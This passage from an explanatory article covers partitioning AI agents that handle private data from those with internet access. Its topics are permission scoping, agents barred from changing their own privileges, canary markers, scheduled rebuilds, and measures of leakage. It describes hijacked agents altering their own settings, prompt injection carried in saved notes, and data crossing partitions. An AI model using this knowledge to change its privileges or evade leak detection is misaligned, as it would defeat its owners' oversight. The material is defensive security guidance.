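In practice, software has to guess which permissions a job needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes working this out when someone assigns the task, because an agent's task already arrives as text that software can read. An attack can't make the agent misuse a credential it never received. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes a small permanent set of permissions plus temporary ones, which draw on a budget that refills over time. The agent can see how much of the budget a route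 would use and choose one that uses less. If it keeps needing the same extra permission, the owner may make that permission permanent. She could still end up with a setup that mixes private data and internet access, but she would have to deliberately approve each step.

Letting an agent's access expire doesn't remove what it has already read. If the internet agent opened the woman's inbox for ten minutes, her emails may remain in its context, transcript and memory, so she should also end the session and delete the records.

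### Settings out of reach and separate keys

A partition can drift only if someone can change its settings, so a company can limit drift by taking that power away from most of its staff, as the role-based form of Lockdown Mode does. The agent shouldn't have that power either. In May 2026, the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). It recommends prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges and having people decide which actions need approval. It also advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, taken literally, would rule out private mode.

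Restrictions on which settings an agent can change must also cover settings added later. OpenClaw once kept a list of settings that an agent must not change. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, the software gained new settings faster than the developers extended the list. A hijacked agent with access to the settings tool could change how commands ran or where credentials went, and the changes survived a restart. OpenClaw now lists the few settings an agent may change through that tool and rejects changes to all others. If the developers forget to list a setting, the agent can't change it, which is inconvenient but doesn't create a vulnerability.

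The woman has no administrator, but she can keep the settings under a separate account on her computer, with a password she has to fetch. She can still change them, but fetching the password gives her a minute to think of a narrower repair. The separate account also stops an agent that runs commands under her everyday account from editing the settings file directly.

Each mode also needs its own credentials. The five governments' guidance treats every agent as a separate party with its own keys, and recommends keeping a register of agents and regularly comparing it with the agents actually running. Any agent or key missing from the register gets no access. With separate keys, the owner can see in the logs which mode did something and cut off that mode alone. However, she has to maintain a second set of accounts, and separate keys don't help if both open the same cloud folder.

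### Planted marker data

These practices all look for ways data could leak, but a marker, often called a canary, can show that it has. The woman might put a false mortgage offer among her files, with an invented account number and an email address she uses nowhere else. If the number turns up in the internet agent's transcripts, or a message arrives at the address, data has crossed the partition. If she puts a different marker in each folder, she can also tell which folder the data came from.

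Markers take almost no effort to add, but the agent in private mode may mistake a false offer for a real one, so its user has to tell it which files to ignore. Their main weakness is that failing to find a marker outside the partition is only weak evidence that nothing leaked. Suppose she has 200 files, one of which is a marker, and a leak takes ten at random. The chance that the leak includes the marker is 5%. With ten markers among the 200 files, the chance that it includes at least one rises to about 41%. A thief doesn't choose at random, so a marker works better if it looks like what he wants.

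A search for the exact text also misses anything the agent has reworded or encoded, as in MCPHunt. Nobody seems to have published a trial of markers in a partition between agents, though skills.cat lists an OpenClaw add-on with an optional canary self-test.

The owner learns more from a marker by testing deliberately. She tells the agent in private mode to send the marker out by every route she can think of, and each attempt should fail. OpenAI recommends that companies include an attempted transfer of sensitive data in the drills they run before giving agents broad autonomy.

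### Rebuilding on a schedule

Rebuilding an agent's environment from a saved configuration removes bridges the owner never knew about. NVIDIA's *Which Stack Enforces YAML-Defined Security Policies for an OpenClaw Deployment?* (2026) describes how NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a container, sets up the sandbox and the egress rules from a policy file before the agent starts. A rebuild from such a file would have removed VanZile's open egress setting, unless he had saved the change there.

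Rebuilding also fixes the opposite problem, where the owner has tightened the configuration but an old container is still running. OpenClaw's audit warns about browser containers older than the current settings and gives the command that recreates them.

Take the user who has a 2% chance each week of creating a lasting bridge, and suppose that a rebuild removes every bridge.

| Time between rebuilds | Chance of a bridge just before the next rebuild |
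|---|---|
| No rebuilds, after a year | 65% |
| 13 weeks | 23% |
| 4 weeks | 8% |
| 1 week | 2% |

Rebuilding limits how long each bridge lasts, but it doesn't make bridges less likely to appear, and a leak takes minutes. It also doesn't remove bridges outside the environment, such as a connector that the woman has authorised in her email account. If half of the bridges were of that kind, 41% of setups would have one after a year, however often their owners rebuilt the environment.

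Rebuilding an agent's environment erases whatever the agent had accumulated, including logins, notes and half-finished work. A user who loses an afternoon's work this way will probably cancel the next rebuild, so anything worth keeping needs to be stored outside the environment. Saved notes can carry a prompt injection into the new environment, so someone should read them before they are copied in.

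### An official way across

Audits and rebuilds don't address the needs that led VanZile to open his egress and Air Force staff to use public networks. OpenAI warns that users may turn to less governed alternatives when controls make legitimate work difficult. It wants the operator to see which boundary blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

A partition therefore needs a hand-off route that takes less effort than a bridge. For the mortgage job, that might be a folder that the internet agent can only write to and the agent in private mode can only read from, a rough software version of a data diode. A small program would check that each file is a table of lenders and rates before moving it across. In the other direction, the woman would type a short request into a form. This would spare her the copying that tempted her to share a folder, and each transfer would leave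 a record.

Somebody has to build the route and extend it for each new kind of job. Until they do, users with that kind of job have the same reason to improvise as before. The route can also carry false rates or, if its fields are too permissive, stolen data.

### What to measure

McGurk's assessments of industrial networks showed that owners can wrongly believe their systems are separate. An organisation with hundreds of agents can't rely on such a belief, but it can measure the following.

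| Measure | Where the figure comes from | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and keys missing from the register | Comparing the register with what is running | Any |
| Leak paths | Toxic flow analysis of all linked deployments together | Any in a partitioned setup |
| Markers that get out | Deliberate attempts by every known route | Any |
| Age of each bridge when someone removes it | The history of the settings | More than one rebuild interval |
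| Temporary permissions past their end date | Comparing the grants with what still works | Any |
| Audit findings that someone has suppressed | The audit's settings | A rising number |
| Hand-offs through the official route, and minutes per hand-off | The route's log | Use falls while the amount of work doesn't |

The number of blocked transfers is a poor measure by itself, because it falls both when users stop trying to break the rules and when they find a way round the firewall. Comparing it with the use of the official route helps, because users who have stopped trying still need to move files and should do so by that route.

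The person who runs a deployment shouldn't be the only one who tests it, since she will try the routes she already knows about. An organisation that can't test every deployment should choose which ones to test at random. If an outside tester examines 60 of them and finds no bridge, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of deployments with a bridge the tester could have found is about 3/60, or 5%. In a company with 1,000 partitioned deployments, 50 could still have such a bridge.
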